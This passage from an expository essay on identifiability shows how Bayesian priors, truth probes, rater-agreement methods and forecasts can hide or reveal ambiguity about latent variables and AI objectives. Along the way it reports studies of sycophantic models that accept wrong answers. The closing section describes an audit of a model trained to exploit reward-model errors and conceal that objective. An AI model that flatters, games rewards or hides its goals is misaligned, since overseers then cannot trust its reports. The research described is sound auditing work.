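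On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every claim in the training set was correct, as the calculation predicts. But when every claim was incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data, although the calculation predicts failure there too. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. One possibility is that some mistakes are more blatant than others, so differences in how wrong the claims are remain after the subtraction.

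The next test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the sequences in the training data were harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe, which had learned only from comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one, less than the 0.75 that CCS could reach with balanced data. Even the 0.87 needs some caution, because a method could score well partly by recognising the style of a weaker model. That model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the harmless sequences, and it had written none of the malicious ones.

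**Questions without answers.** The last dataset mixed maths problems with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from within the maths problems:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

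where $G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores and $\mu$ for their averages. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. Every method below the ceilings came out under 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. At 60% with equal averages, the scores for political opinions vary two-thirds as much as those for maths, so a user couldn't tell from a confident score that the question had an answer. Some methods failed in a different way, by giving the two datasets different averages. The researchers concede that the mixture is artificial and made this easy to do.

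Ensembles use many prominent directions in the hope that one of them is the right one, and labels on easy cases can give more weight to the directions that separate true from false in those cases. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods to favour accuracy over political leaning, and the easy-to-hard probe was the best at finding malware. But neither ensembles nor easy labels, alone or together, worked reliably across the datasets, and no test involved a model that was trying to mislead the method.

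### Removing a known distraction

An analyst could anticipate that the professor in Canavan and colleagues' study would be a distraction. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, show how to remove another distraction, the form in which the model has to answer. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a proposed answer was correct when the model was asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe's AUROC was 0.815 on that question, but it fell to 0.650 when they asked the model whether the answer was incorrect.

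To repair the probe, the researchers ran the model on the same input under different instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other, leaving only the changes caused by the instructions. These changes were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight, and removing those directions from the probe raised its AUROC on the negated question to 0.802. AUROC rose more on other tasks, from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one statement follows from another and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging whether a response is safe. The researchers found each task's directions without using that task's negated question.

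Finding the directions takes no labels, but training the probe requires either labels or the model's own answers to the ordinary question. A probe trained on the model's answers recovers the verdict the model would give if asked plainly, so if training has taught the model to answer plain questions as people expect, the probe will recover the expected answer. The same subtraction, using prompts that differ only in which answer the professor gave, might remove the professor's influence, but someone would first have to suspect that influence.

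### Training for a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues try to change what the model reports instead of reading its activations. During training, they tell the model how good its evaluator is. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a model checked a user's answers to one-digit additions. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, which affected the model's reward for agreeing with wrong answers. The evaluators in training were all moderately to highly suggestible, but the test prompt described one who wasn't suggestible at all.

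The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. Results varied widely, and the method worked well in six of nine training runs but failed in the other three. In another experiment, with politically slanted articles, the descriptions raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% that the original model scored before this training.

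Anyone can check a one-digit addition, and an evaluator who isn't suggestible will mark it correctly. For the corrupted backups, a prompt describing a perfect evaluator could equally lead the model to output what it represents about the backups or what the most careful engineer would conclude from the logs. These two answers are the same on every case in the training data.

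## Telling what the data show from what the prior supplies

When two answers agree on every case in the data, a Bayesian analysis favors one over the other only because of the prior. The result is a single distribution with a mean and an error bar, and it looks the same whether it was determined mostly by the data or mostly by the prior. The flattery example is small enough to separate the two contributions by hand.

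### One score and two priors

Raters give a response a score of exactly 10, which is the sum of its quality $Q$ and the credit $F$ for flattery. Before seeing the score, the analyst treats the two as independent and gives each a normal distribution with mean 0. The variance is $a$ for quality and $b$ for flattery. Once the analyst sees a score $s$, flattery has to equal $s - Q$, so the posterior for quality is proportional to the product of two prior densities:

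$$p(Q \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{Q^2}{2a} - \frac{(s-Q)^2}{2b}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $Q$, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}\,s, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

An analyst who thinks quality varies a lot and flattery adds little might choose $a = 9$ and $b = 1$. The estimate of quality is then 9, with a variance of 0.9 and a 95% interval from 7.1 to 10.9. A colleague who thinks raters mostly reward flattery chooses $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, and estimates quality at 1, with the same variance and an interval from −0.9 to 2.9. The two intervals don't overlap, although both analysts used the same score and did the arithmetic correctly.

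The first analyst's variance fell from 9 to 0.9 because of both the score and the prior, though many people would credit a tenfold reduction to the data alone. The score ruled out every pair of values that doesn't add up to 10, but it fits a quality of 9 with flattery of 1 exactly as well as the reverse. The prior already kept flattery within about 2 of zero, so knowing the sum was enough to place quality near 10.

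More raters don't change this. Suppose each rating has random error with variance 10. Under the first prior, the variance of quality falls to 4.95 after one rating, 1.64 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred, but never below 0.9. Scoring more responses doesn't help either. Both priors predict scores with variance $a + b = 10$, so the analyst can't tell from the scores which prior is right.

### The part of the prior that never changes

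The same thing happens in every model that the data only partly identify. Let $\phi$ be the part that unlimited data would determine, such as the total score, and $\lambda$ the rest, such as quality. The likelihood depends only on $\phi$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\phi, \lambda \mid D) = p(\phi \mid D)\; p(\lambda \mid \phi).$$

The data $D$ appear only in the first factor. The second factor is the prior for $\lambda$ given $\phi$, and no amount of data changes it. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this observation back at least to the statistician Joseph Kadane in 1974. In the example, the first analyst's conditional prior puts quality at 90% of the total, give or take 0.95, whatever the total is.

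*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) describes the consequence as the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch". An analyst can always get a posterior by starting from a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to one, but the data will be completely uninformative about some quantities. For the first analyst, one such quantity is $Q - 9F$, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 90 both before and after the score arrives.

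The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" for Bayesians, a remark that San Martín and González (2010) contrast with Poirier's view. Lindley was right that the calculation can still be done, but this can hide the lack of identification. Flat priors over all numbers would have exposed it, because the posterior for quality would also have been flat, with probabilities that couldn't add up to one. The word "identified" can mislead too. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can make a parameter count as identified in the Bayesian sense when it isn't in the ordinary one.

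In *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, Gustafson (2020) analyzes a real HIV survey that took blood from 787 people and got 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. The share of people with HIV in the sample could be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%. If the analyst gives every possible infection rate among the missing 36 the same prior probability, the posterior for that rate is flat after this or any other survey. If the analyst instead assumes that the people with missing results resemble the others, the estimate is about 7%, and its error bar would shrink toward zero with more data.

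Nobody can test that assumption with these data. But when Gustafson gave the two models equal prior probability, the data favoured the assumption by 3.73 to 1, raising its probability to 79%. The ratio is a side effect of the priors. The other model's flat prior over the four combinations of infected or not and missing or not implies that about half of all results will be missing, and only 5% were. The model that assumes resemblance doesn't imply this, so the low rate counted less against it. If half the results had been missing, the same calculation would have favoured the other model by 3 to 2. Such a ratio, usually called a Bayes factor, can therefore look like evidence about an untestable assumption when it actually measures something else, in this case how well each model's prior fits the share of missing results.

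An analyst can still learn about $\lambda$ indirectly, because the data limit the values it can take. If neither quality nor flattery can be negative, a score of 10 means that quality is at most 10. Within those limits, the conditional prior determines how probable each value is. Moon and Schorfheide show that, even with unlimited data, a Bayesian interval can lie strictly inside the range that the data allow. In the HIV example, a 90% interval based on the flat prior would settle at about 6.8% to 11.0%, excluding values at both ends of the allowed range even though the data gave no evidence against them.

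### Choices that act as priors

An analyst who never writes down a prior still needs some way to choose among answers that fit the data equally well. Training usually determines which answer is chosen, without anyone noticing.

Many developers add a penalty on large values to the training loss. Minimising $Q^2/9 + F^2$ among pairs that add up to 10 gives a quality of 9, the same as the first analyst's estimate, because this penalty is the negative logarithm of that analyst's prior, apart from constants. An equal penalty on both gives 5 for each. The result is a single number with no error bar, so a reader is even less likely to notice the prior.

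Without a penalty, the result depends on where training starts. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts $Q$ and $F$ to reduce the squared error $(Q + F - 10)^2$. Each step changes both by the same amount, so a run that starts from 0 and 0 ends at 5 and 5, while one that starts from 4 and 0 ends at 7 and 3. The result also depends on how the network computes the two numbers. Suppose it computes quality as $3u$ and flattery as $v$, and training adjusts $u$ and $v$. Each step then moves quality nine times as far as flattery, and a run from zero ends at 9 and 1. The factor of 3 has the same effect as a prior that quality varies more than flattery, even though nobody specified one. Preferring the simplest explanation is also a prior, as with the planners used to explain the second slice of cake.

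Flat priors aren't neutral either. *Bayesian Statistics at Work*, a critique of a particle physics calculation, warns that combining several priors can produce a precise posterior almost by itself. Suppose a response's quality is the average of 20 attributes, and the analyst gives each an independent flat prior between 0 and 1. Before any data arrive, the average already has a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.63, because high and low values tend to cancel out.

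### Five checks

The obvious check is to change the prior and fit the model again. It matters how the analyst changes it:

| Prior variance of quality | Prior variance of flattery | Estimated quality | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 4 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Weakening the whole prior, as in the second row, leaves the estimate at 9, which may make it look robust. The estimate moves only when the ratio of the two variances changes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this check that takes little computation. It raises the prior or the likelihood to a power, which strengthens or weakens it, and estimates the new posterior by reweighting samples from the old one. If the posterior responds to the prior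 but barely to the likelihood, the data probably contain little information about the quantity. As in the second row, scaling the whole prior at once leaves the mean unchanged, so anyone checking only the mean would miss its dependence on the ratio. It is therefore worth scaling each part of the prior separately.

An analyst who knows the equivalence class can move along it and check whether the likelihood changes. Subtracting 4 from quality and adding it to flattery leaves the likelihood of the score unchanged, but lowers the posterior density by a factor of about 7,000 under the first prior. That drop comes entirely from the prior, so it is important to check the likelihood alone. When the class is unknown, the curvature of the likelihood at the best fit can reveal it, because the fit hardly changes in directions without curvature. This finds only nearby alternatives, so it would miss a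 distant one such as the reversed explanation, in which the probe detects falsehood instead of truth.

Fitting the model from many random starts can find distant alternatives. If the runs reach equally good fits with different values, the data don't determine those values. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the data do determine them. With the penalty $Q^2/9 + F^2$, every run ends at $Q = 9$ and $F = 1$ wherever it begins, and runs without a penalty also agree if they all begin near zero.

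Simulations let the analyst compare estimates with known values, but the test is too easy if the simulated values of quality and flattery come only from the analyst's own prior. The 95% intervals will then contain the true quality 95% of the time, even though the scores can't identify it. The analyst should also draw the values from a different prior. When the true variances of quality and flattery are 1 and 9 and the analyst assumes 9 and 1, the 95% intervals contain the true quality only about 51% of the time. Gustafson ran this comparison for the HIV example, in the limit of unlimited data. Giving the untestable assumption a 50% chance of being true cut the typical error by 16% across simulated populations in which it held half the time, and raised it by 12% across populations in which it never held. So a prior is worth having if there is a good reason for it. None of these simulations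 would reveal a mistake in the model itself, because the simulated data come from the model.

Finally, the analyst can report a range and leave the choice within it to the reader. Economists often use a method that Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa published in 2021, which keeps the prior for the identified part but replaces the single conditional prior with all those that the stated restrictions allow. As *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) explains, the analyst finds the lowest and highest possible values of the target for each plausible value of the identified part, then averages the lowest values and the highest values separately.

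Suppose flattery adds between 0 and 3 points to the total score, and the posterior for that score has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The lower and upper bounds on quality then have posterior means of 7 and 10, and they differ because we don't know how much of the score comes from flattery. A robust 95% interval for quality, which also allows for error in the score, runs from about 5 to 12.

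*Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that in some economic applications, robust methods showed that much of the apparent information in the standard posterior came from the conditional prior. Reporting every reward function that fits behaviour follows the same principle as these methods. The weakness of this approach is that the range of estimates depends on the restrictions, and without any, quality could be any number. As a compromise, *Estimation Under Ambiguity* considers only priors close to a chosen one. If the analyst accepts a prior variance of 9 for quality but is unsure whether the variance for flattery is 0.5 or 4, estimated quality lies between 6.9 and 9.5.

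Restrictions can also contradict the data. If quality is at most 5 and flattery at most 3, no pair adds up to 10, so the range of possible values is empty. A single posterior may not reveal this conflict. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) computes a posterior for the whole set of possible values and uses the probability that the set is empty to test for misspecification.

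### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian methods to infer language models' objectives and treat a narrowing posterior as evidence that ambiguity about the objective is decreasing. They train a copy of a baseline model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Both models then continue the same prompts. The auditor uses pairs of these continuations, but not the classifier's scores, to infer what the training rewarded.

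The inferred reward of a text $o$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ contains averages of a language model's activations. The weights $\theta$ have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the trained model's text beats the baseline's. The exact posterior is hard to compute, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution in which the weights are independent. They split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

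After each round, Bou and colleagues compute the log-determinant of the posterior covariance. With independent weights, this is the sum of the logarithms of the variances, so it falls as the posterior narrows. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 when they fitted the model in a single round and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy on pairs was about the same (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the sequential procedure effectively eliminates non-identifiability.

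A large fall in the log-determinant doesn't show that the data have resolved the ambiguity. The log-determinant is a sum over all directions, so it can fall a long way because of the directions that the data inform, whatever happens in the others. In the flattery example, an exactly known score makes the joint variance of quality and flattery zero in one direction, which sends the log-determinant to minus infinity, yet the two analysts still disagree about whether quality is 9 or 1.

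The measure also falls almost automatically as comparisons accumulate. In this model, each comparison adds to the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance) an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first text wins. This amount is never negative, so even contradictory comparisons narrow the posterior, and it is largest at $p = 0.5$. Replacing the labels with coin flips would make the posterior settle around zero and narrow at least as fast as it does with real labels. Shuffling the labels would therefore be a good null test.

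Splitting the data into rounds also can't produce information. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the analyst uses all the data at once or a fifth at a time. If the single-round fit used all the data, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or from how thoroughly each procedure optimised it, since five rounds of 3,000 steps provide five times as much optimisation as one. If the single-round fit used only a fifth, the gap reflects the additional data, which narrow the posterior in the directions they inform, whether or not they constrain the others. The gap is also smaller than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 activations per layer, and if each is a feature, a fall of 701 means that the typical weight's variance dropped by 29%.

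Treating the weights as independent makes matters worse, because ambiguity often shows up as correlation. When only a sum is known, a higher value for one part means a lower value for the other. *LR-GLM* (2019) gives the variance that a closely related approximation reports for two correlated normal variables, with true variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $c$:

$$v_1 - \frac{c^2}{v_2}.$$

For quality and flattery, both variances are 0.9 and the covariance is −0.9, so the result is zero. The first analyst would be certain that quality is 9, and the second that it is 1. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) proves that when the true posterior is normal, the kind of approximation Bou and colleagues use also keeps the right mean but understates the variance. The posterior in their work is only roughly normal, and *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) gives an example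 of a non-normal distribution for which such an approximation overstates one variance. Still, a language model's activations tend to be strongly correlated, so the error bars on individual weights are probably too small.

Bou and colleagues' results suggest that narrowing does not guarantee recovery. They also ran the audit on a model trained for helpfulness. With Llama-3.1-8B, the log-determinant was nearly as low on that task (−1,184) as on toxicity (−1,285), but the inferred reward's AUROC for single texts was 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.92 for toxicity.

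Some of the researchers' other checks are good evidence for narrower claims. The inferred reward clearly separates toxic from non-toxic text, which they could test because they had chosen the true reward themselves. Its uncertainty also helps to flag strange inputs. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected texts with an AUROC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.55–0.58 for a toxicity score. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This is less impressive because in a linear model the variance of the reward tends to grow with distance from the average text even under the prior alone.

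The most demanding check was to train the baseline on the inferred reward, because optimisation pushes a model towards texts that the data didn't cover. From the second round onwards, this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. The reward from the first round, which was inferred from less data, failed badly. The model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Even for the later rounds, many other sets of weights might have reduced toxicity equally well. The training also used only the posterior mean, so it didn't test the posterior's width.

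None of these checks changes the prior. An audit that did would be fairly easy to run, because a full posterior covariance matrix for 2,048 weights is small by modern standards. The auditor could compare this matrix with the prior covariance and list the directions in which the variance has barely changed, then refit with different priors in those directions to see which conclusions about the model's objective depend on the prior.

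### A posterior that stays spread out

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example of an analysis that keeps the ambiguity explicit. They infer an agent's preferences from the route it takes to lunch in a simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. The agent may like some places more than others, may be wrong about which are open, and may give in to temptation.

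The model represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward after a delay $d$ by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, the agent prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. A naive agent doesn't foresee that its preference will change as the rewards get closer, while a sophisticated agent does and plans around it. The model puts uniform priors on the agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and computes the joint posterior over a grid of possible values.

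In one episode, the agent reaches the vegetarian café by a long route that avoids a doughnut shop and passes a closed noodle shop. Perhaps it was avoiding temptation, or perhaps it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The posterior keeps both explanations, along with the connections between the agent's possible beliefs and preferences. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, it probably likes noodles a lot, but if it knew the shop was closed, the walk provides no evidence about noodles. An approximation with independent parts, like the Auditor's, would lose these connections.

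When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such walks in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. False beliefs and simple preferences both ranked above temptation. The model ranks temptation low because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of preferences. An agent that likes the café too little would go straight for doughnuts, and one that likes it enough would walk past them. The width of the uniform priors affects how much this counts against temptation, so the ranking comes partly from the prior.

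Another test showed three lunches, two at the doughnut chain and one at the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human participants also chose the café. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the share of people who give an answer doesn't measure one observer's confidence in it, and the margin of error on the 54% includes an even split. People may also share the model's assumptions even if those assumptions are wrong.

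The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the analyst assigns less prior probability to very noisy agents, since noise is the main rival explanation for the inconsistent choices. But 0.59 is so close to one half that readers are unlikely to mistake it for a discovery, and keeping the explanations separate helps the analyst decide what to observe next. For example, if the agent still takes the long route on a day when it can see from the start that the noodle shop is closed, then it wasn't taking that route to get noodles.

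## Checking a recovered variable without true values

Most checks on a latent variable use something observable that should come out differently if the estimate is wrong. For example, nobody can observe how much an agent likes noodles, but anyone can observe which route it takes. The observable may also be how often several measures agree, what happens after a change, or whether the method finds a variable that somebody planted. Sometimes the analyst can also obtain a few true values.

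### Agreement among imperfect measures

Doctors often have several tests for a disease, all of them fallible. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the accuracy of each source of answers using only the answers the sources give. Their key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that the sources err independently, meaning that once we know the true answer to a question, one source's answer gives no further information about another's.

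We can find how many raters this takes by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent observed values. Suppose $m$ raters answer yes-or-no questions. The unknowns are the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" and each rater's accuracy on true "yes" questions and on true "no" questions, for a total of $2m+1$. The data are the shares of questions that receive each of the $2^m$ possible patterns of answers. These shares add up to one, so only $2^m-1$ of them are independent.

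| Measures | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 5 | 3 |
| Three raters | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters | 9 | 15 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last row is a design that Hui and Walter published in 1980. For example, two tests for a disease might be used in a hospital and in a town where the disease is rarer. The second population adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, its share of sick people. If the two shares were equal, the town's results would only repeat the hospital's. The method also requires each test to be equally accurate in both places, as *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes. This requirement could easily fail if hospital patients have more advanced disease that is easier to detect. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts the design to machine learning by using groups of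 items with different predicted scores as the populations. Accuracy may differ between these groups as well, since items with middling scores may be harder for the annotators too.

Even with enough equations, there may be more than one solution. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), three annotators are enough for a single solution if they label enough of the same items and each annotator's table of error rates is invertible. For yes-or-no questions, a table is invertible if the annotator isn't merely guessing.

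The calculation is easy to follow if half the true answers are "yes" and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ their rate of agreement is

$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j).$$

Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give agreement of 74% between the first and second raters, 66% between the first and third, and 62% between the second and third. To work backwards, let $e_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. The formula then becomes $2A_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j$. The three rates of agreement give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

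$$e_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

Hence $e_1 = 0.8$ and the first rater is right 90% of the time. The other two accuracies follow in the same way.

The square root could also be −0.8. The raters would then be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every true "yes" would be a "no" and vice versa. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, call this kind of result identifiability up to label swapping and consider it sufficient for most applications. We can remove the ambiguity by assuming that most raters do better than guessing.

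The method needs a lot of data. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the first rater's estimated accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, and only about 145 questions with known answers would give the same precision. If the third rater were right only 52% of the time, the formula would divide by 0.024 instead of 0.24, and the result would be mostly noise. In larger problems, the usual fitting procedure may also miss the best answer because it guarantees only a locally best one, as *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) points out.

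### When the measures share their mistakes

Now suppose that the second and third raters are copies of one rater who is right 80% of the time. Each agrees with the first rater 74% of the time, and they always agree with each other. The formula gives

$$e_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.48}{1} = 0.23, \qquad e_2^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 1}{0.48} = 1.$$

It therefore estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the better rater only 74%. This mistake can't be detected from the data, because independent raters with accuracies of 74%, 100% and 100% would produce each pattern of answers exactly as often as these raters do.

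A fourth, independent rater would reveal the copies. Four raters can be split into two pairs in three ways. If all four err independently, multiplying the two pairs' values of $2A-1$ gives the same result for every split. With a fourth rater who is right 70% of the time, the results are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.32, and the 0.32 comes from the split that pairs the copies. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) treats the problem more generally, with a model in which groups of classifiers depend on hidden variables of their own.

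Raters' errors can coincide even if they don't copy each other. Suppose every rater is always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each rater's accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives 86% because it counts the extra agreement on easy questions as skill.

Adding raters doesn't help if they all respond to the same misleading appearance. Suppose three raters judge whether a proof looks correct, and its appearance matches the truth 80% of the time. The raters judge the appearance with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and their errors in doing so are independent. The method returns those three figures, and the model would fit perfectly with any number of such raters. But their accuracies about the truth are 74%, 68% and 62%. The method has recovered a real variable, the proof's appearance, which the analyst has mislabeled "correct". The human simulator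 in the server example made the same substitution.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An analyst who used those two as independent raters would have had nearly the same problem as in the example with the copies.

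This measure shows whether models choose the same wrong option, but not how often they are wrong on the same questions. When there are several wrong options, a high rate of identical errors shows that the models share more than difficulty with the same material. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the figure that matters for them is how often the models are wrong on the same questions.

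*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The 87% is better evidence of shared errors than the poor vote, because a majority can do worse than its best member even when errors are independent. For example, if one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

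Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one language model judges others. When the judge is wrong about a question, it marks answers that repeat its mistake as correct and right answers as incorrect. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend using true labels to calibrate each judge-model pair separately.

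To measure flattery, an analyst might compare a probe, an autoencoder entry and another language model's ratings. If the probe was trained on those ratings, its agreement with them is almost no evidence that it measures flattery. It is better to compare the probe with the drop in the reward model's score after someone removes the compliments, because the two measures are likely to be wrong for different reasons.

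### Forecasts of what happens after a change

If all the measures share an error, testing their forecasts under changed conditions may still reveal it. Economists have tested models of choice this way for fifty years, starting with forecasts for a railway that hadn't opened yet.

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building BART, an electric rail system. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls treating it as an "acid test" of a model that extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The model calculates the value of a way of travelling from its features, such as its cost, the wait and the walk to the stop, so an analyst can apply it to a service nobody has used. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened. Because there were no true utilities to compare with, the team interviewed the same people again in 1975 to see how they travelled.

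| Way of getting to work | Actual share in 1975 | Forecast share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. Overestimates were normal for American rail projects. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell in which forecast ridership on ten federally funded systems exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. McFadden's forecast was much more accurate.

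But McFadden adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and therefore underestimated how much it mattered whether they could reach BART by car or bus. It also predicted too many bus riders and carpoolers and too few solo drivers, and these errors almost exactly cancelled out. Someone using the model to decide whether stations needed car parks could have made a serious mistake despite the accurate total. The four shares contain only three independent numbers, so they can't confirm every taste in the model.

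A randomised experiment offers a more detailed test. In 1997 Mexico began the PROGRESA programme, which paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 506 villages either to receive the payments or to serve as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) fitted a model of parents' decisions to data from the control families and from the other families before the payments started, then used it to predict the payments' effects.

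None of the families in the fitted data had received a subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin inferred its effect from children's wages. A child who goes to school gives up what they could earn, so the way attendance varies with wages shows how parents respond to the cost of schooling. Inferring the effect this way assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's work. Data from the control families alone couldn't test that assumption.

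The model predicted attendance to within a percentage point of the actual rate, around 75%, for both girls and boys aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages. It predicted the effect of the subsidy less accurately. For girls, the predicted effect was 10.1 points, within the experiment's estimates of 7.9 to 10.3. For boys, the model predicted a similar effect, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly not statistically significant. Among children who had fallen behind but had finished sixth grade, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though these groups were small.

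The good match in overall attendance came partly from errors that cancelled out. The model tended to predict attendance a few points too low for unsubsidised children of this age, and for boys it then overestimated the subsidy's effect. Anyone checking only attendance under the subsidy would have missed both errors. Even a good forecast doesn't show that every part of a model is accurate. The forecast was better for girls than for boys, yet the model overstated the average wage of working girls by about 28%, and it used wages to predict the subsidy's effect.

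Rawat and Rust cite the published version of this study as evidence that such models can forecast accurately when their identifying assumptions are at least roughly correct. That seems fair for a subsidy like the one in the experiment. But Todd and Wolpin also simulated quite different policies, including a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade. Those forecasts depend on how the model assumes parents plan several years ahead, and comparing attendance after one year barely tests that.

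The timing of the forecast also matters. McFadden's team couldn't adjust its model to fit the 1975 figures. The Mexican results already existed when Todd and Wolpin wrote their paper, so readers have to trust that the results didn't influence the choice of model. An analyst can remove this doubt by publishing a forecast before anyone collects the outcomes.

A forecast can't distinguish between explanations that all predict the same outcome. For example, rewards that differ only by potential shaping would all pass a test in the two-state agent's usual environment, but the agent's last move before a known deadline could distinguish some of them. Before running a test, the analyst should compute what each rival explanation predicts and look for a change to the setup that would make the predictions differ.

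### Planted hidden objectives

Researchers can check a method directly if they create the hidden variable themselves. They have done this by testing autoencoders on artificial features and by training language models to answer wrongly when the prompt mentions Bob. The same approach works for audits in which investigators try to identify a model's hidden objective.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. This result is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to establish a success rate. The teams also couldn't try again with other tools, because by then they knew the objective.

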